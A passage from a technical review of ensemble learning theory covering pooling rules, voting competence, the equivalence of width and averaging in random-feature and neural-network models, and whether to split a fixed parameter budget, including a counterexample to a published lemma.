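An ensemble that pools K members geometrically has the same noise, bias and sampling variance as a single model. Only the optimisation variance falls, and it tends to zero as K grows. The 1/K rule is approximate here because the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance only when the predictions are close together.

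Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that few losses split exactly in this way. If a continuous loss is never negative and is zero only when prediction and label agree, it can split exactly only if the one term containing both is a product of a function of the label and a function of the prediction, as in the expansion of the squared error. Squared distance is the only symmetric loss that qualifies, up to a change of scale. Reversing the arguments of KL(q̊‖q) also breaks the identity.

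*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) studies power means of the class probabilities, which include arithmetic pooling at order 1, geometric pooling at order 0, and the pools between them. But Heskes shows that the losses matched to the intermediate means no longer have an exact split when the probabilities must sum to 1.

### Arithmetic pooling also changes the bias

Gupta and colleagues prove that geometric pooling, which they call dual ensembling, leaves the bias unchanged for any Bregman divergence, while averaging probabilities can raise or lower it. Suppose each seed gives the first class a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chance, so q̊ gives it 0.75. Averaging the probabilities from two independent seeds gives 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5, with chances of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The centre of these predictions, found by averaging their log-odds, is a probability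 of 0.726, and it moves towards 0.70 as more seeds are added.

If the first class is the correct one, the bias therefore rises from 0.288 to 0.321, but the variance falls from 0.112 to 0.057, so the total loss still falls, from 0.399 to 0.378. If the second class is correct, bias and variance both fall. Under arithmetic pooling the total cannot rise, because −log q is a convex function of q. How much it falls depends on the label.

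Gupta and colleagues trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and estimated each quantity from 20 ensembles of each size. The bias stayed nearly constant under geometric pooling and fell under arithmetic pooling. Both methods reduced the variance by similar amounts, so arithmetic pooling had the lower loss on both data sets, though most of its gain still came from the lower variance. The bias may have fallen because networks are often too confident, and arithmetic pooling moderates confident predictions when the members disagree.

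These networks all shared one training set, so their measured "bias" is the divergence from the labels to g(S), which includes the sampling variance. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the true bias or the sampling variance fell. To test such estimates, Gupta and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 50 sets of 1,000 images, and separately into 20 sets of 2,500, and calculated the true bias and variance for training sets of those sizes. Estimates from a single training set put the variance too low and the bias too high. Bootstrap estimates were closer but erred in the same direction, as one would expect if resampled sets vary less than fresh ones.

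Other experiments favour geometric pooling, but they measure the error rate. Rath-Manakidis, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2022), in *Reduction of Variance-related Error through Ensembling*, trained image classifiers on data with some wrong labels. Geometric pooling had a lower error rate than arithmetic pooling or voting at every ensemble size they tested. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) also reports a lower error rate for geometric than for arithmetic pooling, in ensembles of two to eight members that mix audio and video models. Adjusting each model's confidence before averaging the probabilities narrowed the gap.

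The two pools can choose different classes. If three members give a class probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.99, the arithmetic pool gives it 0.46 and the geometric pool 0.65, so only the geometric pool chooses the class that the one confident member favours. Whether that lowers the error rate depends on how often confident members are right. One pool can therefore have the better loss while the other has the better accuracy.

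Rath-Manakidis and colleagues also compared ensembles whose members were all trained on the same wrong labels with ensembles whose members each had their own random set of wrong labels. Using different wrong labels improved the ensemble only slightly. This agrees with the result for simplified networks that averaging over seeds removes most of the variance due to label noise near the interpolation threshold.

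### Diversity as a term in the loss

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, rewrite the ensemble's expected loss as

noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Here, bias and variance refer to the individual members, and diversity is the expected spread under the pooling rule that matches the loss, which for cross-entropy is geometric pooling. When all members come from the same training method, their diversity cannot exceed their average variance, so pooling can at most cancel the variance.

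As with squared error, more diversity lowers the loss only if the members' bias and variance rise by less than the diversity does. Wood and colleagues compared bagged ensembles of networks with 20 and with 100 hidden units on handwritten digits. The small networks were much more diverse, but their ensembles did worse because the networks had higher bias and variance.

Combining models from different families can also reduce the bias, because pooling combines their differing central predictions. Gupta and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with arithmetic pooling. Ensembles that mixed networks of 28, 40 and 52 layers did better than ensembles of 40-layer networks with about the same number of parameters, because the bias fell by more than the variance rose. Mixing networks of different widths gave no such advantage.

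### When voting raises the error rate

Error rate has no exact split of this kind. Suppose 60% of seeds predict class A at some input and 40% predict class B. The central prediction is A, and 40% of seeds differ from it. If A is true, the average error is 0.4, which is a bias of 0 plus a variance of 0.4. If B is true, the bias is 1 and the variance is still 0.4, but the average error is 0.6 rather than their sum of 1.4, because the seeds that differ from the central prediction now reduce the error. The effect of disagreement therefore depends on the label, and Wood and colleagues prove that no rule for combining members removes this dependence.

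Averaging can therefore raise the error rate. Suppose a test set has two classes and, on half of its inputs, 49% of seeds give the true class probability 0.9 and the rest give it 0.1. On these inputs, a single model is right 49% of the time. A large arithmetic pool gives the true class 0.492 and is always wrong, although its cross-entropy is 0.71, compared with 1.23 for the average member. If every seed is right on the other half, pooling raises the overall error rate from 25.5% to 50%.

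A majority vote can have a higher error rate than its average member, but at most twice as high, because the vote is wrong only where at least half the members are wrong. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) proves that adding members never raises the expected loss when the loss is convex. For classification error, once the ensemble is large enough, adding members keeps improving it on inputs where its limiting prediction is right and keeps making it worse where that prediction is wrong.

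Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, give a condition under which voting cannot hurt on average. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on a random test input. The ensemble is "competent" if, for every t between 0 and ½,

P(t ≤ W < ½) ≥ P(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t).

On inputs where W is below a half, voting lowers the members' average error by W, to zero. On other inputs, it raises the error by at most 1 − W. Competence means that, for every t, reductions of at least t are at least as common as increases of at least t. The total reduction is therefore at least as large as the total increase, so the vote's error rate is no higher than the members' average. The example above fails the condition at t = 0.49, because half the inputs have W = 0.51 and none has W between 0.49 and 0.5.

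Theisen and colleagues found that the condition held in nearly all their tests, which included image classifiers, random forests and fine-tuned language models. The exceptions were slight violations on two language tasks with small test sets, possibly due to noise.

How much a competent ensemble gains depends on the ratio R of the members' disagreement rate to their average error rate. With C classes, the relative fall in error lies between

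[2(C − 1)/C] R − (3C − 4)/C and R.

For two classes this range is R − 1 to R. If members err on 10% of inputs and any two disagree on 4%, voting can reduce the error to 6% at best. For ten classes the lower limit is 1.8R − 2.6, so a gain is guaranteed only when R exceeds about 1.44. The measured gains rose almost linearly with R, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings.

Models that fitted their training data exactly gained less from ensembling. For bagged random-feature classifiers, R and the gain both peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell. For ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10, R fell below 1 only when every member fitted the training set exactly. Ensembles of 25 fine-tuned BERT models had R below 1 and small gains on all seven language tasks. Gains for random forests levelled off instead of falling, because a decision tree stops growing once it fits its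 data. Many large language models do not fit their training text exactly, so these results alone do not imply that ensembles of such models gain little.

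## Why width and averaging can lead to the same predictor

Ensembles of models that fit their training data exactly often gain little, possibly because the models are already wide. In random-feature models, widening removes much the same variance as averaging over seeds, so averaging very wide models removes little more.

### A noisy kernel that settles as the model widens

A random-feature model with p features makes its predictions through an estimate of the kernel k:

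kₚ(x, x′) = (1/p) [φ(ω₁, x)φ(ω₁, x′) + … + φ(ωₚ, x)φ(ωₚ, x′)].

Its prediction is f(x) = kₚ(x)ᵀ(Gₚ + λI)⁻¹y, the formula for the infinite-width limit f∞ with estimated similarities in place of exact ones. The seed affects the prediction only through these estimates.

Each entry of the estimate averages p independent terms, so its variance shrinks as 1/p. If the features are Gaussian and k(x, x) = 1, for example, the estimate of k(x, x) has a standard deviation of 0.14 with 100 features and 0.014 with 10,000. So as p grows with the training set fixed, the optimisation variance goes to zero, leaving only the sampling variance.

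Widening and ensembling both average over random features, but at different stages of the calculation. Take a single training example with target y and no ridge penalty. Let aⱼ be the value of feature j at the training input and bⱼ its value at the test input. The prediction is

f = y (a₁b₁ + … + aₚbₚ)/(a₁² + … + aₚ²).

A wider model adds more terms to both sums before dividing, whereas an ensemble divides within each member and then averages the quotients. An average of quotients generally differs from the quotient of the averages, so the two methods need not agree.

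### Exact agreement for Gaussian features

The two methods do agree for the features that Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*. The values of these features at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance k.

Hold the features' values at the n training inputs fixed. These values and the labels determine the weights θ, but the features' values at a new input x are still random. For Gaussian variables, the average of one variable given the others is a linear function of them. The average value of a feature at x is therefore k(x)ᵀG⁻¹ times the list of its n training values, and the variance around that average is

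r²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀG⁻¹k(x).

The prediction at x is a weighted sum of feature values, so its average is k(x)ᵀG⁻¹ times the model's predictions at the training inputs. When p ≥ n and there is no ridge penalty, those predictions equal the labels, so the average is k(x)ᵀG⁻¹y, which is f∞(x). This holds whatever values the features took at the training inputs. An infinite ensemble of p-feature models therefore makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model for every p ≥ n.

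The same argument gives the variance. With the training values fixed, the prediction varies around f∞(x) with variance r²(x)‖θ‖²/p, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Averaging over the training values as well gives the formula that Dern and colleagues state for p > n + 1:

Var_O(f | S) = r²(x) × yᵀG⁻¹y/(p − n − 1).

The factors r²(x) and yᵀG⁻¹y do not depend on p. The first is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that treats the unknown function as a random draw with covariance k. This variance measures how uncertain the function's value at x remains once its values at the training inputs are known. The second is the squared norm of f∞, which is larger when the function has to vary more sharply to fit the labels.

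With 100 training examples, the denominator is 9 at p = 110, 99 at p = 200 and 299 at p = 400. Doubling the width from 200 to 400 therefore cuts the optimisation variance to about a third, while doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly halves it. The variance follows a 1/p rule only when p is much larger than n.

The bias and the sampling variance stay the same across this range because the average over seeds is f∞ at every width. This is also why a large ensemble in Lin and Dobriban's example had an error of 0.78 at every width from 110 to 400. Their features, which are random projections of the inputs, are not Gaussian, but they have a useful symmetry. Flipping the sign of the part of a test input that lies outside the span of the training inputs leaves the training features unchanged and gives an equally likely draw of the features, so that part's random contribution averages to zero.

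### A general claim and the lemma behind it

The features of real networks are not Gaussian. A standard hidden unit, for instance, outputs exactly zero for many inputs. Dern and colleagues therefore tried to prove the equivalence under much weaker conditions. They require that certain products of feature values are rarely extreme, and that the features almost surely let the model fit any labels exactly. When p > n and there is no ridge penalty, they claim that an infinite ensemble matches the infinitely wide model at every input.

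They split each feature's value at the test input into a linear combination of its training values and a remainder. They choose the coefficients, k(x)ᵀG⁻¹, so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the training values. The linear part contributes exactly f∞(x) to every member's prediction, as in the Gaussian case. The equivalence then depends on the remainder's contribution averaging to zero over seeds, which is their Lemma 3.1.

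For Gaussian features the lemma is true, because uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent. In general, uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other, and the lemma can fail. A case with one training example of label 1 is enough to show this. Let a be a random feature's value at the training input, and let u = a² be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. Let the same feature's value at the test input be

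b = √3(u − 1)/a.

The averages of a² and b² are both 1. The average of ab = √3(u − 1) is 0, so the kernel between the two inputs is 0 and the infinitely wide model predicts 0. The features are bounded and a is never zero, so this case meets the lemma's conditions.

A model with p features predicts √3(U − p)/U, where U is the sum of the u's over those features. With two features, U is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the predictions are −1.73, 0 and 0.58. An infinite ensemble of two-feature models predicts their average, −√3/6 or about −0.29, while the infinitely wide model predicts 0.

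| Features per member | Infinite ensemble | Infinitely wide model | Standard deviation of one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.289 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 10 | −0.047 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | −0.0044 | 0 | 0.087 |

The gap arises because U is in the denominator, so a sum that is too low by some amount moves the prediction further than one that is too high by the same amount. For large p the gap is close to √3/(4p).

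The mistake is in the proof of the lemma in the paper's appendix. The proof has to show that the product of a feature's remainder and its training value still averages to zero after division by a number that is greater than 1 and depends on the same training value. Dern and colleagues take many independent draws and argue that dividing the products cannot move their average further from zero. This holds for a single product, but positive and negative products may have different divisors and no longer cancel. In the example above, the products are −0.866 and 0.866. If the other features in the model contribute a total of 1 to U, the divisors are 1.5 and 2.5, and the results are −0.577 and 0.346, which average −0.115.

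The paper's page in the ICML proceedings showed no correction as of March 2026. Its experiments would not easily have revealed the problem, because they compared ensembles of 10,000 members with the infinite-width curve, using 200 features per member and six training points, and a gap of order 1/200 is hard to see on a plot. With ReLU features and p close to n, Dern and colleagues did see clear differences, which they attribute to numerical instability, and smoother features reduced them. Instability is a plausible cause, but some of the difference could be the gap itself.

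The equivalence is also exact for some non-Gaussian features. Jacot and colleagues' derivation requires only that a feature's expected value at the test input, given its values at the training inputs, be a linear function of those values. For other features, the two predictors generally differ by an amount that shrinks as 1/p when the training set is fixed.

### Why a small gap can still matter for the error

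At p = 100 in the example, the gap of 0.0044 is a twentieth of one member's standard deviation, so an ensemble would need about 400 members to reduce its remaining random variation to the size of the gap. The two predictors are therefore hard to tell apart at a single input for ensembles of practical size.

The expected errors of the infinitely wide model and the infinite ensemble of 100-feature models can differ by more than this suggests. Suppose the true value at the test input is −1. The infinitely wide model has a squared error of 1, and the ensemble has a squared error of (1 − 0.0044)², or about 0.991. The ensemble's error is lower by about 0.009, slightly more than the 0.008 that a single member's variance adds. If the true value were +1, the ensemble's error would be higher by about the same amount.

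A shift in the average prediction changes the squared error in proportion to the shift, unless the prediction was already correct. The change in error is therefore of order 1/p, the same order as the optimisation variance. An infinite ensemble can be better or worse than the infinitely wide model, and the difference can be as large as the gain from averaging.

### How a ridge penalty changes the limit

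With a ridge penalty, the two predictors differ even for Gaussian features. Jacot and colleagues prove that the average of many p-feature models with penalty λ is close to an infinitely wide model with a larger penalty, λ̃. This effective penalty is the positive solution of

λ̃ = λ + (λ̃/p) [d₁/(λ̃ + d₁) + … + dₙ/(λ̃ + dₙ)],

where d₁ to dₙ are the eigenvalues of G. The approximation error in their theorem is of order 1/p.

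If the training inputs are all dissimilar, the eigenvalues are equal. Setting them to 1 reduces the equation to λ̃ = λ + (n/p)λ̃/(1 + λ̃). The table gives its solutions for 100 training examples.

| Features per member | Effective penalty, λ → 0 | Effective penalty, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 110 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.10 |

With 50 features, an ensemble of unpenalised members acts as if it had a penalty, like the feature-subset ensembles of LeJeune and colleagues. This effect disappears once the members are over-parameterised. Dern and colleagues prove a related result for under-parameterised members without assuming Gaussian features. Under a mild condition, their infinite ensemble equals kernel ridge regression with a transformed kernel.

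An ensemble can behave like an infinitely wide model with a given penalty if its members use a smaller penalty. In the example with 200 features, members with a penalty of 0.055 together behave like an infinitely wide model with a penalty of 0.1. With 110 features, the members need a penalty of only 0.017.

Jacot and colleagues tested the approximation on 100 images of the digits 7 and 9. The averaged models had almost the same test error as the kernel regression with the effective penalty. They repeated the test with cosine features, which are not Gaussian. The errors still matched when p was at least n. With 1,000 images, they matched closely once p exceeded about a tenth of n.

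Their error bound becomes useless as λ approaches zero, because its constant grows without limit. For small λ, Dern and colleagues instead compare the infinite ensemble with the infinitely wide model at the same λ. They prove that the difference between the two predictions changes by at most a constant times the change in λ, with the same constant for all test inputs in a closed, bounded region. Since they take the difference to be zero at λ = 0, they conclude that it is at most Cλ for some constant C.

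That conclusion holds for Gaussian features. For other features, the difference at λ = 0 may not be zero, and the proof also uses the faulty lemma when λ > 0. A corrected bound would probably be the sum of a 1/p term and a term proportional to λ. The constant can be large near the interpolation threshold. For Gaussian features it contains the factor p/(p − n − 1), which with 100 examples is about 12 for 110 features and about 2 for 200.

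### Lazy networks

The argument carries over to neural networks through the neural tangent kernel, which is the kernel that stays fixed in the lazy limit. It measures the similarity of two inputs by how much a small weight change that moves the output at one also moves the output at the other. At finite width, it depends on the random starting weights, just as kₚ depends on the random features.

*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (Geiger, Jacot and colleagues, 2019) estimates how this randomness affects the trained network. For networks with h units per layer, the kernel's random variation has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√h, and the network's output varies by the same order. The number of parameters p grows as h² at a fixed depth, so the standard deviation falls as p^(−1/4) and the optimisation variance as 1/√p. Quadrupling the parameters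 therefore halves the variance of a network, whereas in a random-feature model far past the threshold it cuts the variance to a quarter. This difference matters when comparing one large network with several small ones that have the same total number of parameters.

To test this scaling estimate, which is not a full proof, Geiger and colleagues trained five-layer networks on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones. The test error of single networks peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell slowly. The error of an average of 20 networks was nearly flat beyond the threshold, as expected if greater width mainly removes optimisation variance. The excess error of single networks over the average should fall as p^(−1/2), and fitting the exponent gave −0.42.

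One source of optimisation variance can survive at infinite width. In the lazy limit, a network that starts with output f₀ ends training with the prediction

f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀG⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

where f₀(X) lists its starting outputs at the training inputs. The starting output is random at any width under the standard scaling, so the final prediction is random too. It has the same role as the weight w₂ that training never changed in the two-weight linear model. An ensemble can average it away, and so can subtracting f₀ from the output before training. Geiger and colleagues found that this subtraction made no qualitative difference in their experiments, probably because they had enough data to make the leftover variance small.

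### Networks that learn features

*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) compares lazy networks with networks that learn features, using ensembles of 20 for each. In both regimes, the random variation in the output falls as 1/√h, where h is the width. Within each regime, the test error of the averaged networks is nearly independent of width, which suggests that averaging reproduces the infinite-width network of the same regime. The two regimes have different limits, so an ensemble of feature-learning networks need not resemble the fixed-kernel limit of the lazy regime.

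Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) argue for this agreement in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*. They write the trained network's kernel as its infinite-width value plus a random deviation of order 1/√h. To leading order, this deviation averages to zero over seeds, so it largely cancels in an ensemble. A single network's prediction is within order 1/√h of the infinite-width prediction, while the ensemble's average prediction is within order 1/h, the same rate as in the one-example case above. The argument extends to feature learning because the final kernel also varies around a fixed infinite-width value.

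The remaining gap may explain a result the simple equivalence does not predict. On the digits, Geiger and colleagues found that averages of networks just past the threshold did slightly better than averages of much larger ones. The effect was stronger for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Single networks just past the threshold, with 40 to 64 channels per layer, were about 67% to 72% accurate on average, and averaging 20 of them raised accuracy to 80.5% to 80.7%. The best single networks, with 1,280 channels, reached about 77.5%, and averages of wider networks did no better than the average of the 64-channel ones.

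Geiger and colleagues suggest that the kernel's change during training, which is larger in narrower networks, improves the average predictor. They estimate that this changes the test error by an amount of order 1/h, the same order as the effect of the optimisation variance. Finite networks can therefore beat their infinite-width kernel once ensembling removes that variance.

In a neural-network test, Dern and colleagues also found only partial agreement between ensembles and a single large network. They trained three-layer networks on 12,000 housing records, where an exact fit becomes possible at about 80 units per layer. As they widened the ensemble members from 20 to 110 units, the ensemble's errors became more correlated with those of a single large network. But two large ensembles agreed with each other much more closely than either did with the single network. The single network apparently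 still had optimisation variance that the ensembles had averaged away. Dern and colleagues suspect that large single networks train less stably, but they did not test this.

### When the seed's variance limits performance

A wide network's optimisation variance may be small and still make up most of its error. Atanasov and colleagues showed this with small fully connected networks that learned polynomial functions of ten inputs. For each setting, they drew 20 training sets and 20 sets of starting weights and trained a network on each of the 400 combinations. Widths ranged from 30 to 2,150 units, and training sets from 30 to about 10,000 examples. They subtracted each network's starting output, so the infinitely wide lazy network had no optimisation variance.

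Lazy networks always had higher error than their infinite-width limit, and averaging the predictions of 20 of them brought the error close to that of the limit. Networks that learned features did better than the infinitely wide lazy network on medium-sized training sets but worse on large ones. Most of the variance came from the starting weights, and the share of the error that averaging could remove grew with the number of training examples.

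The growth occurs because, on these tasks, the error of the infinitely wide lazy network falls as 1/n², while the optimisation variance at a fixed width levels off at a value proportional to 1/h. The two are equal when n is proportional to √h, so making the network 100 times wider raises this n only tenfold.

The rate depends on the task. If the infinite-width error falls as 1/n^β, the crossover comes at n proportional to h^(1/β). Atanasov and colleagues expect a β below 2 on many realistic tasks, which would postpone the crossover for wide networks. With β = ½, a network 100 times wider would need 10,000 times as much data to reach it. The model size at which ensembling becomes pointless therefore depends on the amount of data and the difficulty of the task.

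Feature learning also delays the crossover. Networks with more feature learning had lower optimisation variance at every training-set size, and their final kernels were better aligned with the target function. On two classes of CIFAR-10 images, feature-learning ResNets also did better than lazy ones, and the lazy ones gained more from ensembling.

Atanasov and colleagues also compared two ways of averaging networks 100 units wide trained on a linear target. Averaging the trained networks' kernels and then fitting once gave a lower error than averaging the networks' predictions. The difference was large for lazy networks and negligible for networks that learned features strongly. Averaging kernels is the closest counterpart to widening a random-feature model, so the order of averaging and fitting still mattered in practice for lazy networks of this size.

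## One large model or several smaller ones at the same budget

An ensemble of K members with p parameters each has as many parameters as one model with Kp, so a fair test of ensembling compares the two on the same training data. Comparing the ensemble with one of its own members, as the 1/K rule does, ignores the improvement a single model could get from the extra parameters.

### Random features without a penalty

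For Gaussian features with no ridge penalty, the ensemble and the single model have the same average prediction over seeds whenever p ≥ n, so only their optimisation variances differ. The variance of one p-feature model is proportional to 1/(p − n − 1), as the earlier derivation showed. The ensemble's variance is therefore proportional to 1/[K(p − n − 1)] and the single model's to 1/(Kp − n − 1). Their ratio is

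1 + (K − 1)(n + 1)/[K(p − n − 1)].

The ratio is always above 1, so the single model always has the lower expected error. With 100 training examples and four members it is:

| Features per member | Features in the single model | Ensemble's variance ÷ single model's |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 440 | 9.4 |
| 200 | 800 | 1.77 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 1.25 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 1.04 |

Splitting the budget does the most harm when it puts the members close to the interpolation threshold. If the members differ in size, unequal weights can limit the harm. Chen, Jiang and Zhang (2026) averaged linear models of many sizes in *Double Descent, Ensemble Emergence, and Large Model Averaging in High-Dimensional Multimodel Prediction*. The error peak remained when they weighted the models equally, but flattened when they gave less weight to the models near the threshold.

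Dern and colleagues prove a bound on how far apart the two predictors can be for more general features. Their single model uses all the members' features together. The informal version in the main text suggests that the difference becomes negligible as p grows, but the formal version in the appendix is weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂ − δ₃, the average squared difference between the predictions is at most

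ε + O(1/p), where ε = √[log(2/δ₃)/λ_min].

λ_min is the smaller of 1 and the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel table G. The probabilities δ₁ and δ₂ allow for feature draws that estimate the kernel badly. The term ε contains neither p nor K, so it does not shrink as the members widen. It is always above 0.83, and for δ₃ = 0.05 it is at least 1.9. If the labels are of order 1, the theorem therefore permits a large disagreement at any width. The proof also bounds quantities that grow with the squared labels, but ε has no label term, so a factor seems to be missing.

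The comparison can be made much more precise for Gaussian features. The ensemble and the single model both fit the training labels exactly, so they differ only through the random part of the test features. The single model also has the smallest weights that achieve this fit, so the expected squared difference between the two predictions at x equals the ensemble's variance minus the single model's. This difference in variance is roughly proportional to (K − 1)(n + 1)/(Kp)², which falls faster than either variance. With four members of 2,000 features, the two predictions typically differ by a fifth of the single model's standard deviation across seeds.

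Dern and colleagues found that ensembles whose members had 200 random features, trained on 12 housing records, had almost the same test error as single models with the same total number of features. With so many features per example, the ensemble's excess variance under the Gaussian formula is at most 7% for any K. Ensembles of three-layer networks with 256 units per layer, trained on 12,000 records, also roughly matched single networks of the same total size.

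### One model wins when the penalty is tuned

Ruben and colleagues tune the ridge penalty separately for each number of models. They prove that, for a fixed total number of random features, the lowest achievable error rises whenever the features are split among more models, so a single large model does best. The only exception is a target that contains nothing the model can learn.

Their proof compares models at equal bias, where "bias" means the error that averaging over seeds leaves behind. In their formulas this error depends on λ and p only through an effective penalty κ. Let D₁ be the sum of η/(η + κ) over the eigenvalues η of the kernel, which is roughly the number of directions the model fits. Then

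λ = κ(n − D₁)(1 − D₁/p),

so a wider model needs a larger λ to reach the same κ. If D₂ is the sum of the squares of the same fractions, their expressions for the variance over seeds at fixed κ rearrange to

C/(p − p₀), with p₀ = D₂ + (D₁ − D₂)²/(n − D₂).

Neither C nor p₀ depends on p. Without a penalty, p₀ equals n, which gives the Gaussian formula except for its −1. The ensemble has variance C/(Kp − Kp₀), and a single model with Kp features has variance C/(Kp − p₀), which is always smaller. So for any ensemble, there is a single model of the same total size with the same bias and less variance, and tuning λ can only improve that model further.

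With made-up values of D₁ = 60 and D₂ = 45, and n = 100, p₀ is about 49. An ensemble of four members with 200 features each then has 1.24 times the variance of one model with 800. Without a penalty the ratio was 1.77, so a penalty also narrows the gap.

When p is much larger than n, the penalty is small and the labels have no noise, Ruben and colleagues find that the error depends on K and p only through their product, apart from smaller terms, so splitting a fixed budget barely raises the error. They tested this on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 1,024 ReLU features in total. The best achievable error rose with K at every training set size, but with few examples the rise was noticeable only once p fell to about n. With many examples, the width of each member limited what it could learn, and splitting raised the error more. The classification error followed the same pattern, whether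 the members averaged their scores or voted.

The theorem implies that when every model uses its best penalty, an ensemble of smaller models can beat a larger model only if the ensemble has more features in total. Having more features does not guarantee that it will.

The proof treats the features as Gaussian, an assumption that other researchers have justified rigorously only for single models. It can fail for very small models. In the earlier one-example case, where the kernel between the training and test inputs was zero, suppose the true value at the test input is −1. The average of two models with two features each has an expected squared error of 0.88. One model with four features has an error of 1.06, or just under 1 with its best penalty. The ensemble has the lower error because its average prediction happens to be shifted towards the truth. The shift shrinks as 1/p, so the example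 is weak evidence about large models.

### Budgets smaller than the training set

For members much smaller than the training set, Ruben and colleagues work out how fast the error falls as the total budget Kp grows. They let p grow as (Kp)^ℓ and K as (Kp)^(1−ℓ). At ℓ = 1 all the growth goes into width, and at ℓ = 0 it all goes into adding members of a fixed size. The error falls as (Kp)^(−s), with

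s = min{2αℓ min(r, 1), 1 − ℓ + 2αℓ min(r, ½)}.

The first expression comes from the bias and the second from the variance over seeds. The exponent α is the rate at which the kernel's eigenvalues decay, and r measures how easy the task is. A larger r means that the target depends mostly on the directions that the kernel favours, which a model learns first. With α = 1.5, the exponents are:

| Task | s when K and p grow equally fast (ℓ = ½) | s when only p grows (ℓ = 1) |
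|---|---|---|
| Hard, r = 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Easier, r = 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Easiest, r = 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Error always falls fastest when only the width grows. On hard tasks, those with r below ½, the bias dominates and s is proportional to ℓ, so putting any of the budget into extra members slows the fall. On easier tasks, the variance dominates once ℓ is large enough, and growing both the width and the number of members comes close to the best rate.

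Ruben and colleagues estimated α ≈ 1.33 and r ≈ 0.038 for two-class CIFAR-10, and α ≈ 1.46 and r ≈ 0.14 for MNIST, so both tasks are hard in this sense. By their formula, doubling the budget of a single model lowers the error by about 7% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on MNIST. If the growth is split equally between K and p, the error falls by about 3% and 13%. Their measured exponents agreed with the predicted ones.

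### Why an untuned penalty favours splitting

The theorem no longer holds when the penalty is badly chosen. In the linear model of LeJeune and colleagues with as many features as examples and as much noise as signal, suppose the budget allows 76% of the features. A single unpenalised model that uses the whole budget is close to the interpolation threshold, and its error above the noise is 4.24. Averaging two unpenalised models with 38% of the features each lowers this to 1.12. One model with 76% of the features and the best ridge penalty lowers it to 0.72, because the penalty reduces variance more effectively than splitting does.

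Deng and Shi (2021), in *Ensembling With a Fixed Parameter Budget*, reached the same conclusion using the random-feature formulas of d'Ascoli and colleagues. They describe splitting a model as trading an "ensemble gain", the variance that averaging removes, against a "shrinkage cost", the extra bias of smaller members. With a small fixed penalty, splitting a model in two helped mainly when the budget was no larger than the training set. At the interpolation threshold, every split from 2 to 50 members helped. A larger penalty removed the advantage.

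They then compared a single model at its best penalty with an ensemble that had the best number of members at a fixed, very weak penalty. The data had ten examples per input dimension and equal amounts of signal and noise.

| Budget ÷ training examples | Single model, best penalty | Weak penalty, best split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The split nearly matched the tuned penalty but never beat it. At the largest budget, splitting did not help narrow the gap, because the error rose as K grew.

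### Splitting image networks

An ensemble of small networks can have a lower loss than one large network of the same total size, which researchers call the memory-split advantage. Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, measured this advantage for two families of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for a transformer translating German into English. For each budget, they trained ensembles of 1, 2, 4, 8 or more networks, changing only the layer width to keep the total size the same.

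One standard WideResNet, with 36.8 million parameters, classified 80.60% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. An ensemble of sixteen networks, each a quarter as wide, reached 82.52% with the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped every architecture at its standard size and failed to help only at a few of the smallest budgets. As the budget grew, the best ensemble had more and larger members.

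Untuned regularisation can't explain all of the advantage of splitting. Chirkova and colleagues ran every comparison twice, once without weight decay or dropout and once after tuning both for each network size. For the image classifiers, tuning shifted the best split towards fewer, larger members, as one would expect if splitting partly acts as a regulariser. But the advantage remained, including when they replaced the coarse grid of settings with a more careful search for WideResNets, which raised the best accuracy to 82.75%. The tuning favoured the single network, because they chose each member's settings for its own accuracy and not for the ensemble's.

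Random features and networks also differ in how their variance depends on size. Geiger and colleagues estimate that a network's variance falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of its parameter count. Suppose a network that uses the whole budget has optimisation variance V. A member with 1/K of the budget then has variance √K × V, and averaging K of them gives V/√K. The average of sixteen members would have a quarter of the single network's variance.

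Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, found rates that fit this picture. After they rescaled each model's confidence to suit the test data, the gap between a single network's loss on CIFAR-100 and its limit shrank roughly as the parameter count to the power −0.5. For an ensemble of K networks, the gap between its loss and its own limit shrank as K to a power slightly above −1. Power laws fitted to measurements on six trained networks were usually enough to predict the best split for a given budget, or one next to it.

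Ruben and colleagues attribute any failure of their theorem in well-tuned deep ensembles to feature learning, because lazy networks behave like kernel methods. The square-root rate also weakens this inference. Their budget counts independent random features, but the parameters of a lazy network are not independent in this way. So even in a lazy network, splitting the budget among smaller models could reduce variance more than widening one model does. Whether splitting lowers the error depends on how much the average predictor changes as the members become narrower.

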